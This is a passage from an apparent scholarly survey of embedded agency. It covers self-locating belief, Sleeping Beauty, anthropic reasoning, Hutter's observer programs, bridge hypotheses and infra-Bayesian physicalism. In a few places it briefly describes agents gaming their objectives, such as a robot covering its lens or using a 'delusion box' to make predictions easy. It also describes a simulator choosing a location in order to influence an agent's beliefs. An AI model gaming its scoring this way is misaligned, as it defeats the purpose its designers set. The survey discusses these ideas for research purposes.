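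In 2014 MIRI released Botworld, a cellular automaton containing robots whose computations are part of the world. The announcement, *New Report*, lists Orseau and Ring's formalism among the concrete alternatives to the Cartesian agent, along with two from the safety community: Vladimir Slepnev's models of updateless decision theory, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents that build successors. It presents Botworld as a toy example of the universes that such formalisms are about. Researchers could write a specific game in Botworld, program a robot and watch what happened, which they could not do with Orseau and Ring's equation.

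Fallenstein and Soares's paper, whose title includes the words "space-time embedded intelligence", followed within months. MIRI announced it on 6 May in *New paper* (2014). In the abstract, Fallenstein and Soares write that Orseau and Ring's approach fits the real world better than the traditional one, and they include the interview in their references. The paper appeared in the proceedings of an artificial general intelligence conference in Quebec City that August, and Orseau was one of the three editors.

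By the time MIRI (2015) released Soares's report on 22 January 2015, the framework had moved from the title to a critical footnote. The word "embedded" stayed in use. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein described an agent "embedded within and computed by" its universe, much as Orseau and Ring had described agents that the environment computes and can modify. Soares and Fallenstein knew the 2012 paper well, but the resemblance does not prove that they took the phrase from it. Demski and Garrabrant, who later used the word to name the subject, also cite the paper.

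## Self-locating belief in philosophy

In Orseau and Ring's equation, the agent begins as the contents of one block of memory. Its designer knows which block, but the agent may not. Even if it had a complete description of the world, it might still have to work out which part of the description referred to itself. Philosophers call a belief about who, where or when one is a self-locating belief. By 1979 they had a formal way to represent such beliefs, and by 2002 they had competing rules for assigning probabilities to them.

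### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail kept getting thicker, but he never caught up. Then he realised that he was the shopper, stopped, and straightened the sack in his cart.

Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped when he came to believe "I am making a mess", and he argues that replacing "I" with any other term spoils the explanation of why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. "This man is making a mess" doesn't explain it either, because Perry could have pointed at his own reflection in a mirror at the end of the aisle, believed this truly, and walked faster to catch the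 man.

Philosophers call words like "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them and when. Perry argues that indexicals are essential to explaining some actions. For example, a professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon sits in his office until he comes to believe that it starts now.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes two gods who lack no fact about their world. They know exactly which possible world they inhabit, a possible world being a complete way that things might be. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that perhaps they see every part of their world equally well and so can't tell where they are looking from.

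Some philosophers would reply that there is a second possible world, just like the first except that the gods have traded places, and that the gods don't know which of these worlds is theirs. Lewis answers that even a god who knew he was in the first world would still not know which of its two mountains he lives on.

### Centred worlds

On the usual theory, the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds, the ones in which the belief is true. This can't distinguish "I am on the tallest mountain" from "I am on the coldest mountain" for a god who knows his world. Lewis therefore uses smaller possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes a centred world as a triple

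$$\langle w, t, i \rangle,$$

a world w together with a time t and an individual i in it. "I am on the tallest mountain" corresponds to the set of triples in which i is on the tallest mountain of w at time t. Ordinary beliefs about the world are a special case, in which the set includes either all the centres of a given world or none of them.

Lewis credits the idea of centring to W. V. Quine, who in 1969 considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to be on a roof. But a world may contain two such cats, one on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws, and it makes no sense to ask whether the cat wants that world or fears it. Quine solved this by marking a point in the world, inside one of the cats.

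Perry preferred to leave the contents of belief unchanged and distinguish them from belief states. Everyone in the state "I am making a mess" looks in their own cart, but each believes something about a different person. Lewis was sure that Perry's account worked as well as his own but thought it more complicated. Centred worlds have the practical advantage that one can distribute probabilities over them.

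Lewis uses an example to show why a decision-maker needs self-locating beliefs. An amnesiac knows that he is lost either in a library at Stanford, where the way out is down, or in one at Harvard, where it is up. He also knows that there is an amnesiac in each. If both go down, one gets out and the other doesn't, so the same world contains a good outcome and a bad one. If he gives probability 0.7 to being the man at Stanford, going down gives him a 70 per cent chance of getting out and going up gives him 30 per cent, even if he has no doubt about what the world is like. Lewis concludes that decision theory would change "very little" if centred worlds replaced possible worlds.

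### Why ordinary conditioning fails

That is roughly right for a single choice, but not for learning over time. The standard Bayesian rule, conditioning, says that after learning E, an agent's credence (degree of belief) in A should be

$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(A \wedge E)}{P(E)}.$$

If P(A) is 1, conditioning on any E that the agent could learn leaves it at 1, and if P(A) is 0 it stays at 0. This is harmless if A is a claim whose truth doesn't change, such as one about the atomic number of lead. But a professor who looks at the clock at noon is certain that it is noon, and at one o'clock he should be certain that it isn't. He can't make that change by conditioning on any evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, which allows for uncertain evidence, has the same problem.

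The encyclopedia sorts the proposed repairs by comparing belief updating to conversation. When a man shouts "my pants are on fire", his listener has to translate this into "his pants are on fire". A person who inherits beliefs from yesterday's self has to translate them too. Namjoong Kim's rule shifts the belief directly, so a credence of 0.7 on Wednesday that it is raining today becomes a credence of 0.7 on Thursday that it rained yesterday. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Meacham instead carry over beliefs about the world, such as that it rains on Wednesday, and work out the self-locating beliefs from those. Michael Titelbaum carries over beliefs in claims that the agent is sure have kept the same truth value.

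Someone who knows the date gets 0.7 from all of them. The hard cases involve people who have lost track of time.

### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known case of this kind comes from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. She knows all this. When she wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed heads?

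There are three possibilities: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), and tails and Tuesday (T2). Elga argues for 1/3 as follows.

- Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. T1 and T2 feel exactly alike, and the same facts about the world hold in both, so she should find them equally likely. Hence P(T1) = P(T2).
- Suppose instead that she learned it was Monday. The researchers don't need the result until Tuesday, so they might as well toss the coin on Monday night. Her credence that a fair coin will land heads on a future toss should be 1/2. Hence P(H1) = P(T1).
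- The three probabilities are equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3.

Counting wakings gives the same answer. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, about 500 wakings follow heads and 1,000 follow tails, so a third of all wakings follow heads.

The argument for 1/2 starts with Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday, which was 1/2. She knew then that she would wake up, so waking doesn't rule out any possible world and gives her no reason to change her credence. The answer 1/3 also conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Roughly, under this principle, if you are certain that you will have some credence tomorrow, without learning anything or suffering any mental mishap, you should have it today. On Sunday a "thirder" is certain that on Monday her credence in heads will be 1/3, but her credence on Sunday is 1/2.

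Elga accepts this and concludes that the principle is false. On his account, Beauty's position in time is irrelevant to the coin on Sunday but becomes relevant when she wakes. Her credence in heads is then 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and the weighted average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

"Halfers" also face a difficulty. If P(H1) is 1/2 and tails is split evenly, T1 and T2 get 1/4 each. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, conditioning raises her credence in heads to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Lewis, who defended 1/2 in a 2001 reply to Elga, accepted this result. Other halfers stay at 1/2 on Monday too, and have to explain why they seem not to be conditioning. Having a credence of 2/3 that a fair coin will land heads, before anyone has tossed it, seems more suspect than giving up Reflection for people who take amnesia drugs.

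Bets don't settle whether Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3, because her break-even price depends on how many bets count. Suppose she can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. If she buys one at every waking, she breaks even at a price of 1/3 of a dollar, because she buys two losing tickets if the coin landed tails. If the researchers count only one ticket per experiment, she breaks even at 1/2 of a dollar.

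*Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, a post on LessWrong, finds errors on both sides and follows a 2007 analysis by Radford Neal. Neal does without self-locating propositions. Beauty conditions on everything she experiences, treated as the plain fact that someone has had exactly this experience. For example, let the radio play one of k equally likely songs at each waking. The chance that Beauty wakes at some point to the song she now hears is 1/k after heads and 2/k − 1/k² after tails, so her credence in heads should be

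$$\frac{1/k}{1/k + 2/k - 1/k^2} = \frac{1}{3 - 1/k}.$$

With only one song, and no other difference between the wakings, the credence in heads is 1/2. With two songs it is 0.4, and with a hundred it is about 0.334. Human experience is so detailed that the answer is practically 1/3, while for a program that someone runs twice on identical input, it would be 1/2. It is odd that the answer depends on the number of songs.

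### Counting observers

Cosmologists face a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) points out that a black hole has a tiny chance of emitting any object, including a human brain in any given state. In a large enough universe, every possible observation therefore almost certainly occurs somewhere, whichever theory of the universe is true. The fact that someone sees a certain reading on an instrument is then no evidence for one theory over another. To test a theory, I need to know how likely I am to see that reading if the theory is true.

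Bostrom starts from the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers in your reference class, meaning the observers you count yourself among for this purpose. In his simplest example, the world is a dungeon with a hundred prisoners, each in a cell. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90 per cent confident that his cell is blue. As *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) explains, a follower of this rule begins with a prior about the physical world that ignores observers, then updates on being this person in this place.

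The self-indication assumption changes the prior itself. It treats your existence as evidence that there are many observers. If $h_n$ is the hypothesis that n observers exist in total, then

$$P_{\text{SIA}}(h_n) = \alpha\, n\, P(h_n),$$

where α makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The two assumptions disagree about a machine that tosses a fair coin and creates two people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails. Someone who wakes up in this world, and knows nothing else, should have a credence of 1/2 in heads under self-sampling alone and 2/3 under self-indication. If heads creates a million people, self-indication gives 99.9999 per cent. Bostrom finds this hard to believe even for a fair coin, and he adds that self-indication would recommend near-certainty even if heads had started with a chance of one in a thousand. (The formula then gives 99.9 per cent.)

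He turns this into an objection with the story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally plausible theories, one on which the universe contains a trillion trillion observers and one on which it contains a trillion times as many. When they are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories, the philosopher tells them not to bother, because self-indication already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely.

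But self-sampling has an awkward consequence too, the doomsday argument. Suppose you are roughly the 60 billionth human, and that there will be either 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion. The chance of having your birth rank is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second, so learning your rank multiplies the odds of the smaller total by 1,000. Self-indication cancels this exactly, since it multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the total number of humans, and learning your birth rank divides by the same number. Bostrom credits Kopf and colleagues with first showing this, in 1994. He thinks this cancellation may be the best point in self-indication's favor, but he looks for another way to resist the doomsday argument.

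Bostrom eventually replaced self-sampling with a rule about moments instead of whole lives. According to a review of *Anthropic Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the rule is to treat your present "observer-moment" as a random sample from a class of such moments. This connects to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes twice if the coin lands tails and once if it lands heads. Weighting each outcome by its number of wakings gives heads a probability of 1/3, while leaving the coin's odds alone gives 1/2.

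### Duplicates

Duplicating a person raises the same question as waking one person several times. Suppose a scientist tells you that she will put you to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she will make no duplicates of you, and if it lands tails, she will make 99 exact ones. Each person will then wake up in an identical room.

| | Credence in heads on waking | Credence in heads after learning that you are the original |
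|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling only | 1/2 | about 0.99 |
| With self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Each row of the table gives a result that is hard to accept. With self-sampling alone, you become 99 per cent sure of heads just by learning that you are the original, even if the scientist hasn't tossed the coin yet. With self-indication, you wake up almost certain that a fair coin landed tails. The table assumes that your reference class contains only you and any duplicates. Leaving the duplicates out would avoid the first result, but Bostrom argues that you must include anyone you can't tell apart from yourself, because otherwise you give zero probability to something you may later discover to be true.

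Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, considers a villain who learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him. The villain is safe, but the duplicate will suffer if it doesn't surrender. Elga applies the principle that made T1 and T2 equally likely, and concludes that the villain should take seriously the possibility that he is the duplicate. The threat to the duplicate therefore gives him a reason to surrender. Decision theory deals with what copies should do, as opposed to what they should believe.

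### Agreement and dispute

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers generally agreed by 2022 that the Bayesian rules need to be amended or supplemented to handle self-locating beliefs, but they had not settled on how.

Some philosophers doubt that self-locating beliefs are special. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever retell the supermarket story with someone who looks for Clark Kent and keeps running into Superman. This person also acts differently after learning that the two are the same man, and no "I" is involved. Cappelen and Dever also deny that self-locating beliefs explain action. In their example, Mike's pants are on fire, and he and his friend Andy may both believe that Mike is burning and want Mike to drop and roll. Mike is the one who does it because only he can move his body directly.

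This account works well for a reflex but less well for an agent that plans with a map, because the agent has to work out which body on the map its commands will move. The encyclopedia makes the related point that people may be unable to act without self-locating beliefs, even if some possible beings could. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he had in mind in 1979.

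One can accept self-locating belief and still object that Lewis's theory doesn't fit desire. In *Selfless Desires*, Nolan (2005) observes that people have preferences about outcomes in which they don't exist. A centred world always has somebody at its centre, so it is unclear how to represent such an outcome as something the person wants. The encyclopedia lists replies in Lewis's defence. The difficulty matters for any agent that has to weigh its own destruction against other outcomes.

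### What the philosophers took for granted

In their item on anthropic reasoning, Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent should reason when several copies of it may exist. Elga and Bostrom had posed that question years earlier, with formal rules and numbers, and they were not the first. Elga traces Sleeping Beauty to unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff and to a 1997 paper by the game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who gave reasons for two answers and chose neither. Lewis credits Perry, who credits Hector-Neri Castañeda's papers from the 1960s.

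Some of these cases are ordinary for embedded agents. The drug in Elga's example resets Beauty's beliefs to what they were before she slept, and restoring an agent's computer from a saved copy does the same to the agent's beliefs. The forgetful button-presser that illustrated Orseau and Ring's work on memory is in much the same position as Beauty.

The philosophers' possible worlds already specify which of their parts are observers. Lewis explains how an amnesiac in a library could work out who and where he is by reading. He notices what he is seeing, and he reads that exactly one person in the world is in that perceptual situation. This works only if the books list perceptual situations. A physical description of a universe, or a program that computes it, specifies particles or cells, and someone must supply a bridge hypothesis about which of them amount to seeing a bookshelf. Quine's version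 of a centred world assumes less than Lewis's, since it marks only a point in space and time. Lewis suggests marking an inhabitant instead, which requires having already identified the inhabitants.

The rules for counting observers depend on this even more heavily. Engineers sometimes run one program on two processors in step, as a check on each other. If that makes two observers, self-indication doubles the prior weight of a world with such a machine relative to a world with a single processor. If it makes one, the weights stay the same. Neither assumption specifies whether the machine counts as one observer or two.

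The reasoner in these theories is also usually logically omniscient, meaning it knows everything that follows from what it knows. Lewis notes that 2 + 2 = 4 and 123 + 456 = 579 are both true in every world, so a theory based on sets of worlds can't explain how someone could believe one and not the other. He sets the problem aside and invites readers to think of his subjects as "hyper-rational creatures".

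Uncertainty about mathematics can also make an agent uncertain about where it is. Suppose the researchers replace the coin with a distant digit of π that Beauty hasn't calculated, and wake her once if it is even and twice if it is odd. The digit is the same in every possible world, so a logically omniscient Beauty would know it before she went to sleep, and her credence would pose no puzzle. But a real person or machine would be as unsure of the digit as of the coin. Elga's argument doesn't carry over directly, because its second step relies on the known chance of a future toss, and a digit of π has no chance of being different.

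## Finding the observer inside a model of the universe

A program that computes a universe does not label which events are someone's observations. A physicist who wants to predict what a particular camera will show next therefore needs a rule for finding the camera in the program's output and reading its signal. Hutter proposed writing this rule as a second program and counting its length as part of the theory's length.

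### Hutter's two programs

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, begins with cosmology. Models of the world have grown from one with the Earth at the centre to ones with billions of galaxies, and some physicists now propose many separate universes. The larger models have usually predicted more, but each one also raises the question of why we are in this place and not another. Hutter argues that if models keep growing, they eventually stop predicting anything. His extreme case is a string made by writing out the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, one after another:

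$$110111001011101111000\ldots$$

A very short program can print an infinite string that contains every finite string of bits, including a complete digital recording of our universe. But predicting anything with that string requires knowing where the recording starts, and specifying that place takes about as many bits as the recording itself.

Cosmologists who propose vast multiverses face a milder form of this problem. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) explains that they often add something like Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, and then need a criterion for who belongs to the reference class. Hutter doesn't need this criterion because he starts from one observer's actual data.

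He assumes that an observer's experience is a single string of bits that grows with time. To avoid disputes about human minds, he uses a video camera as the observer. Let q be a program that generates a universe $u^q$, and let s be a program that reads $u^q$ and extracts what the camera records. With U for the universal machine,

$$u^q = U(q), \qquad o^{sq} = U(s, u^q).$$

The program s contains the camera's position, its orientation and what it is able to register. Hutter calls the pair (q, s) a complete theory of everything. Among all pairs that reproduce the observations so far, he selects the one with the smallest

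$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s),$$

and runs it forward to predict the next observations.

For a worked example, suppose the camera has recorded a million bits, and compare four theories that all reproduce them. The lengths are invented.

| Theory | Universe program (bits) | Observer program (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical laws and a starting state | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 |
| All binary numbers in order | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 |
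| All computable universes | 100 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
| A list of the camera's data | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,010 |

The 20-bit theory has the shortest universe program, but with the observer program included, its total is almost a million bits longer than that of physics. It also fails at prediction, because the recorded bits occur in the string followed by a 0 and also followed by a 1. The observer program therefore needs another bit for each new observation. In the list of data, the camera is easy to find because the universe contains only the camera's record, but there are no laws to predict with.

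In the theory of all computable universes, the observer program has to pick out the right universe before it can find the camera. It usually does this by including the 1,000-bit program for that universe, followed by the 300 bits of location. The total length therefore exceeds the physical theory's total by a constant. Hutter concludes that this multiverse predicts nothing on its own but is nearly as good as the best physical theory once someone has found that theory.

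Physics also appears to contain real randomness. Hutter handles this by adding the number of bits needed to record the chance events, which is $|\log_2 P|$ if the theory gives the data probability P. If the physical theory treated a tenth of the camera's million bits as fair coin flips, its total would rise to 101,300 bits, still far below the totals for the list and the binary numbers.

### What an address costs

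Hutter estimates that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity might take about 20,000 bytes, and he guesses that the shortest version is perhaps a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. About $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so giving the Sun's number in a list of them takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one of seven billion people takes 33, so the whole address comes to 111 bits. By this count, moving humanity out of the centre of the universe added very little to the length of the description compared with what astronomers gained in predictive power.

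The figure of 111 bits is too low, though, because the lists of stars and people presuppose a program that can recognise stars and people in a record of particles. Coordinates avoid this problem, and fixing a point in the visible universe to the nearest metre and second takes roughly 330 bits. But the observer program must still turn the particles near that point into the observer's data. For a camera, reading the voltages on a cable may be enough, but nobody knows how long the program would have to be for a brain.

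Hutter argues for counting length by assuming that we live in one of the computable universes, and that every program up to some large length L is equally likely to be the one that generates it. Adding bits after a program's end doesn't change what it does, because the machine never reads them, so a program of length l has about $2^{L-l}$ padded versions. A 1,300-bit theory therefore has about a thousand times as many versions as a 1,310-bit theory, and we are about a thousand times more likely to be in the universe it generates. For simplicity, the proof assumes an observer who sees the whole universe. Hutter calls the premise that all programs are equally likely "universal self-sampling". Unlike Bostrom, he samples from all places, with or without life, and uses the data to exclude the wrong ones.

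Weighting every pair by its length, as Solomonoff would, instead of keeping only the shortest, can give different probabilities to observers who have the same data. If one copy of you has an address ten bits shorter than another's, you should think you are about a thousand times more likely to be the first copy, although nothing you can see distinguishes them. This contradicts the principle that led Elga to treat Beauty's two tails wakings as equally likely. A fixed-length index, such as Hutter's 75 bits for any star, gives every copy the same weight. But an infinite universe has no such index, because infinitely many places cannot share the same positive probability, so anyone who assigns probabilities to them has to accept unequal weights of some kind.

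The choice of universal machine also matters here, because it shifts program lengths by a constant that may easily exceed ten bits. Such a shift doesn't affect the comparison between 1,300 bits and a million, but it may overturn a claim about which of two copies you probably are.

### Schmidhuber and the everything-list

Hutter took the multiverse of all computable universes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 1997 and developed it in a 2000 report. According to Hutter, that report already discusses observers and mentions sampling the universes that are consistent with our existence, but only informally. Hutter separated the observer's experience from the universe, and counted the information needed to find the observer within a universe as well as the information needed to find the universe. His shorter 2010 paper, *Observer Localization in Multiverse Theories*, makes the same case.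 Leuenberger's argument about the shortest description of a brain relies on this idea.

A similar rule came out of the everything-list, a mailing list about theories on which all possible universes exist, whose members included the computer engineer Wei Dai and the programmer Hal Finney. Under their rule, the weight of a moment of experience is the universal prior of the string that describes it. The shortest program for such a string will often compute a universe and then pick the string out of it, so it has the same two parts as Hutter's theory. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates Dai's posts on the list to between 1998 and 2010. The list's version may therefore be older than Hutter's paper, but the date range is too wide to tell. Hutter's is the earliest full formal definition found.

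### Bridge hypotheses

The safety community approached the problem by asking how to design a machine that can learn about a world it belongs to. Yudkowsky set out his thoughts on Facebook, and Rob Bensinger turned them into a series of posts in late 2013 and early 2014. In *Naturalized Induction*, which collects the series, Bensinger (2020) asks for an algorithm that learns from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it believes exist.

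Bensinger's main example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees colours in groups of four. It has seen four groups so far, the first being cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta. Cai supposes that it is the central tile in a three-by-three grid, that every tile is black, white or grey, and that the four colours come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east. On one hypothesis, black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta, and fairly complicated laws govern how the tiles change. Another hypothesis has simpler laws but a more complicated rule for turning tiles into colours. Both fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different colours next. Bensinger calls the rule that connects tiles with colours a bridge hypothesis.

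Bensinger warns against penalizing complicated bridges too little or too much. With no penalty, an agent could believe that the universe is a single apricot, each of whose atoms has its own link to some elaborate experience. If the penalty on even slightly complicated bridges were too large, the agent would decide that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations. The apricot resembles the string of all binary numbers, which has a short universe program and an enormous observer program, and the world of sensations resembles the list of camera data. Hutter's score weights the two kinds of complexity equally, bit for bit. Bensinger worries that designers might choose the wrong weighting but does not propose one, so Hutter's account is more complete on this point.

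In the posts, a bridge can connect an experience to the agent's own hardware as well as to its surroundings. For example, a machine that can sense how much memory it is using can infer that the universe contains a computer with at least that much memory. A bridge can also connect a decision to the movement that follows. Since hardware changes, the agent has to consider how a change would affect its experience. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) imagines a modification that would make Cai perceive its environment as smells instead of colours. The agent also needs to know which physical conditions would leave it with no experience at all, which is the subject of the anvil problem. Designers could write a fixed bridge into the machine, but it would be right only if they knew the true physics and the hardware never changed.

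One reader of the posts doubted that an agent needs explicit bridges, since AIXI's best program might already contain a rule for deriving its inputs from a physical model. The reader has a point, because any pair (q, s) amounts to a single program that outputs the observations, and Solomonoff's prior already includes that program. Keeping the two parts separate is still useful because it lets Hutter distinguish knowledge of the world from knowledge about one's place in it, and it lets Bensinger's agent have goals about the physical world, such as turning tiles grey, instead of goals about what it will see.

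### Sensors that change

Hutter's observer program can be any program, so his theory can cover some changes to an observer's hardware, such as a new sensor. For example, the program might read one camera until Tuesday and a different one afterwards, or read a memory chip instead of a camera.

However, the theory assumes that the observations form one string in a known format. Suppose engineers add a microphone to the robot. Someone has to decide whether its signal belongs in the record and, if so, how to interleave its bits with the camera's. Hutter needs that decision first, because he selects theories by comparing them with the record. Bensinger and Yudkowsky wanted the agent to be able to make such decisions itself.

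The other gap is that the theory places the observer inside the world, but not the ideal scientist who compares theories. Hutter assumes that the observer is a computable process inside a computable world, which is true of a camera. But no program can always find the shortest pair (q, s), as the scientist must, so the scientist does not fit into any of the universes being compared. The observer also takes no actions, so the theory does not cover how a choice might change the world or the observer.

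Readers also asked whether Orseau and Ring had already solved the problem. Yudkowsky answered that their framework was still basically Cartesian, because it lets the environment modify the agent but keeps the two distinct. Their equation has a special place for the agent's memory, whereas a naturalized agent would have to discover which part of the world is its memory.

### Soares's three questions

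In his 2015 report, Soares tried to state the problem of naturalized induction as precisely as Solomonoff had stated the problem of sequence prediction. Solomonoff's problem has a set of environments, a way to score predictions, and a weight for each environment. Soares found that all three become open questions when the agent is part of the environment.

Soares asks which environments an algorithm might have to learn about. Scoring it on all computable environments would be strange, because almost none of them contain it. One could restrict the set to environments that embed the algorithm, but "embed" is hard to define, because with a sufficiently contrived code the motions of a rock's atoms can represent the steps of any computation. Hutter's score penalises such a code heavily, since the code itself would have to contain most of the results, but it doesn't define embedding. Soares adds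 that the set must include the real universe, whatever that turns out to be. For example, an agent built by nineteenth-century scientists to consider only Newtonian worlds could never have discovered relativity.

Scoring is harder because an embedded agent can change what it has to predict. Solomonoff's score penalises a predictor for each bit according to the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. Suppose a robot gives probability 0.9 to every bit that its camera sends. The penalty is $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or about 0.15 per bit, which adds up to 152 over a thousand bits. If the robot covers the lens, it can predict darkness with certainty and receive no penalty. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used a delusion box for much the same purpose. A telescope might raise the robot's penalty by bringing in light that is hard to predict, even though the robot would learn more. Soares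 asks whether agents should get credit for building new sensors, or for making their surroundings more predictable, and leaves both questions open.

Finally, he asks how to weight the environments. The weights should favour simple worlds, but simplicity may be hard to define over "possible realities". Hutter's sum of lengths is a reasonable measure if every possible reality is a program, but otherwise there may be no programs whose lengths can be summed.

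### Dai's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, considers whether an agent could manage without bridges. Bensinger argues that learning requires something that supplies new information and something that the information changes. If Cai had colours and beliefs about tiles but no connection between them, it would collect data and never use it. Bensinger names updateless decision theory as one possible exception, crediting the suggestion to Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Dai, but admits to not understanding the theory well enough to judge.

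Updateless decision theory is Dai's rule that an agent should choose the mapping from inputs to actions that it judges best before any input arrives. The agent works out what would happen in each possible universe if its program followed a given mapping. It does not revise the probabilities of those universes when it receives an input.

In early March 2014, Dai asked Bensinger on LessWrong whether this theory had already solved the problem Bensinger was writing up. He argued that logical facts have physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, implies that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one, whatever the computer is made of. What an agent's program outputs on a given input is also a logical fact, and it has consequences wherever something in the universe computes that program. The agent can therefore ask what would follow in all the universes it cares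 about if its program gave output X on input Y. Dai saw no need for special hypotheses about agents and their experiences. An agent must still judge whether a physical system carries out a certain computation, but any general intelligence needs that ability.

Suppose a universe program contains a computer that runs the agent's code and opens a valve when the output is 1. The agent knows its own code and tries to prove statements of the form "if this code outputs 1, then the universe turns out like this". To prove one, it has to discover that certain voltages in the computer follow the steps of the code, but it doesn't need to believe that those voltages are "me". Such an agent would have a reason to keep anvils away from the computer, since smashing it would remove something that the agent's output controls.

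Yudkowsky replied that the theory might supply one aspect of a bridge but was not a full solution. In his own formulation of the theory, the agent chooses among mappings from sequences of sensory input to actions, so the form of the input is already fixed. The theory also relied on an unspecified "math intuition module" to recognise that a physical process computes the same thing as the agent's program. It did not settle which prior over universes to use, how to find the processes equivalent to oneself, how to reason with a model smaller than the world, or how an agent made of parts should modify itself.

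Dai agreed that the prior was an open problem. He thought that good theories of logical uncertainty might solve much of the rest, and that reducing one problem to another that researchers must solve anyway counts as solving it. He also asked why an agent would need more than a preprocessor that converts sensor input into a standard digital format. Yudkowsky asked how the agent should reinterpret its input after gaining a new sensor. He preferred an agent that could choose to treat any event in its memory as an observation. One could also describe the upgrade as the agent building a successor with different senses, but then the agent would need a theory of when to trust a successor. Bensinger objected to Dai's standard for a solution, saying that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier.

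Dai was right that an agent can make decisions without first settling where it is. But updateless decision theory assumes an answer to the question of which places in a universe compute the agent's program, and this is Soares's question about embedding in another form. Dai's preprocessor is adequate for a machine whose builders foresee all its sensors, but it does not help one that has to work out for itself what a new device measures. The theory is also a rule for acting, so someone who wants to know what the camera will show next still needs a theory of prediction.

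### Later formal attempts

Also in 2014, Orseau studied agents that can move or copy themselves to other machines. His model has a set of "slots", each of which can hold an agent with its own inputs and outputs. He asked whether an ideal agent would agree to have its program copied into a second slot, and whether it would still agree if one copy would later be deleted, as in science-fiction teleportation. The answers depend on how the agent's value function defines its future, for instance as what happens in one slot or as what happens to its copies. The model makes precise the question about identity from Orseau and Ring's earlier paper, but it does not help an agent find itself in a physical universe, because it specifies the slots in advance.

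Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, took part in the 2014 discussion under the name Squark. She proposed scoring a program by how well the universe turns out if a simple abstract robot runs it, with a Solomonoff prior over the universe's bits and no separate bridge hypotheses. In late 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a much more developed theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. An infra-Bayesian agent's hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can leave much of the world undescribed. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over the set.

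In the physicalist version, each hypothesis jointly describes the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. Suppose one lamp is lit only if program f outputs 1, and a second lamp is always lit. If f does output 1, both lamps are on, but only the first is evidence that anything computed f. The agent applies the same test to its own source code to find which inputs the universe runs it on. Those inputs are its observations, so it doesn't need a separate address to locate itself in the universe.

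This is the most direct answer so far to the question of what it means for a universe to embed an algorithm. One counterintuitive consequence, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle, is that the agent can never consider it bad for the universe to run an additional computation, other things being equal. Most people would object to someone running a detailed simulation of a person in agony, but this agent cannot directly prefer that the simulation not be run.

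AXRP's *14* (2022), a podcast interview with Kosoy, also describes a danger in counting the length of bridges against a theory. If the true theory needs several hundred bits to locate the agent in an ordinary universe, a false theory in which someone is simulating the agent in a place that is easy to describe may gain an advantage. A simulator who wanted to influence the agent could choose such a place on purpose. In Hutter's terms, a longer universe program could then reduce the total length by shortening the observer program.

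In the 2025 work by Meulemans and colleagues, agents predict their own actions together with their percepts, and each hypothesis assigns probabilities directly to that combined history. A hypothesis may contain a physical universe and a rule for finding the agent in it, but it doesn't have to. This makes it possible to prove theorems about agents that model one another, but it keeps the fixed channels that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to do without.

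## Reasoning about a world larger than the reasoner

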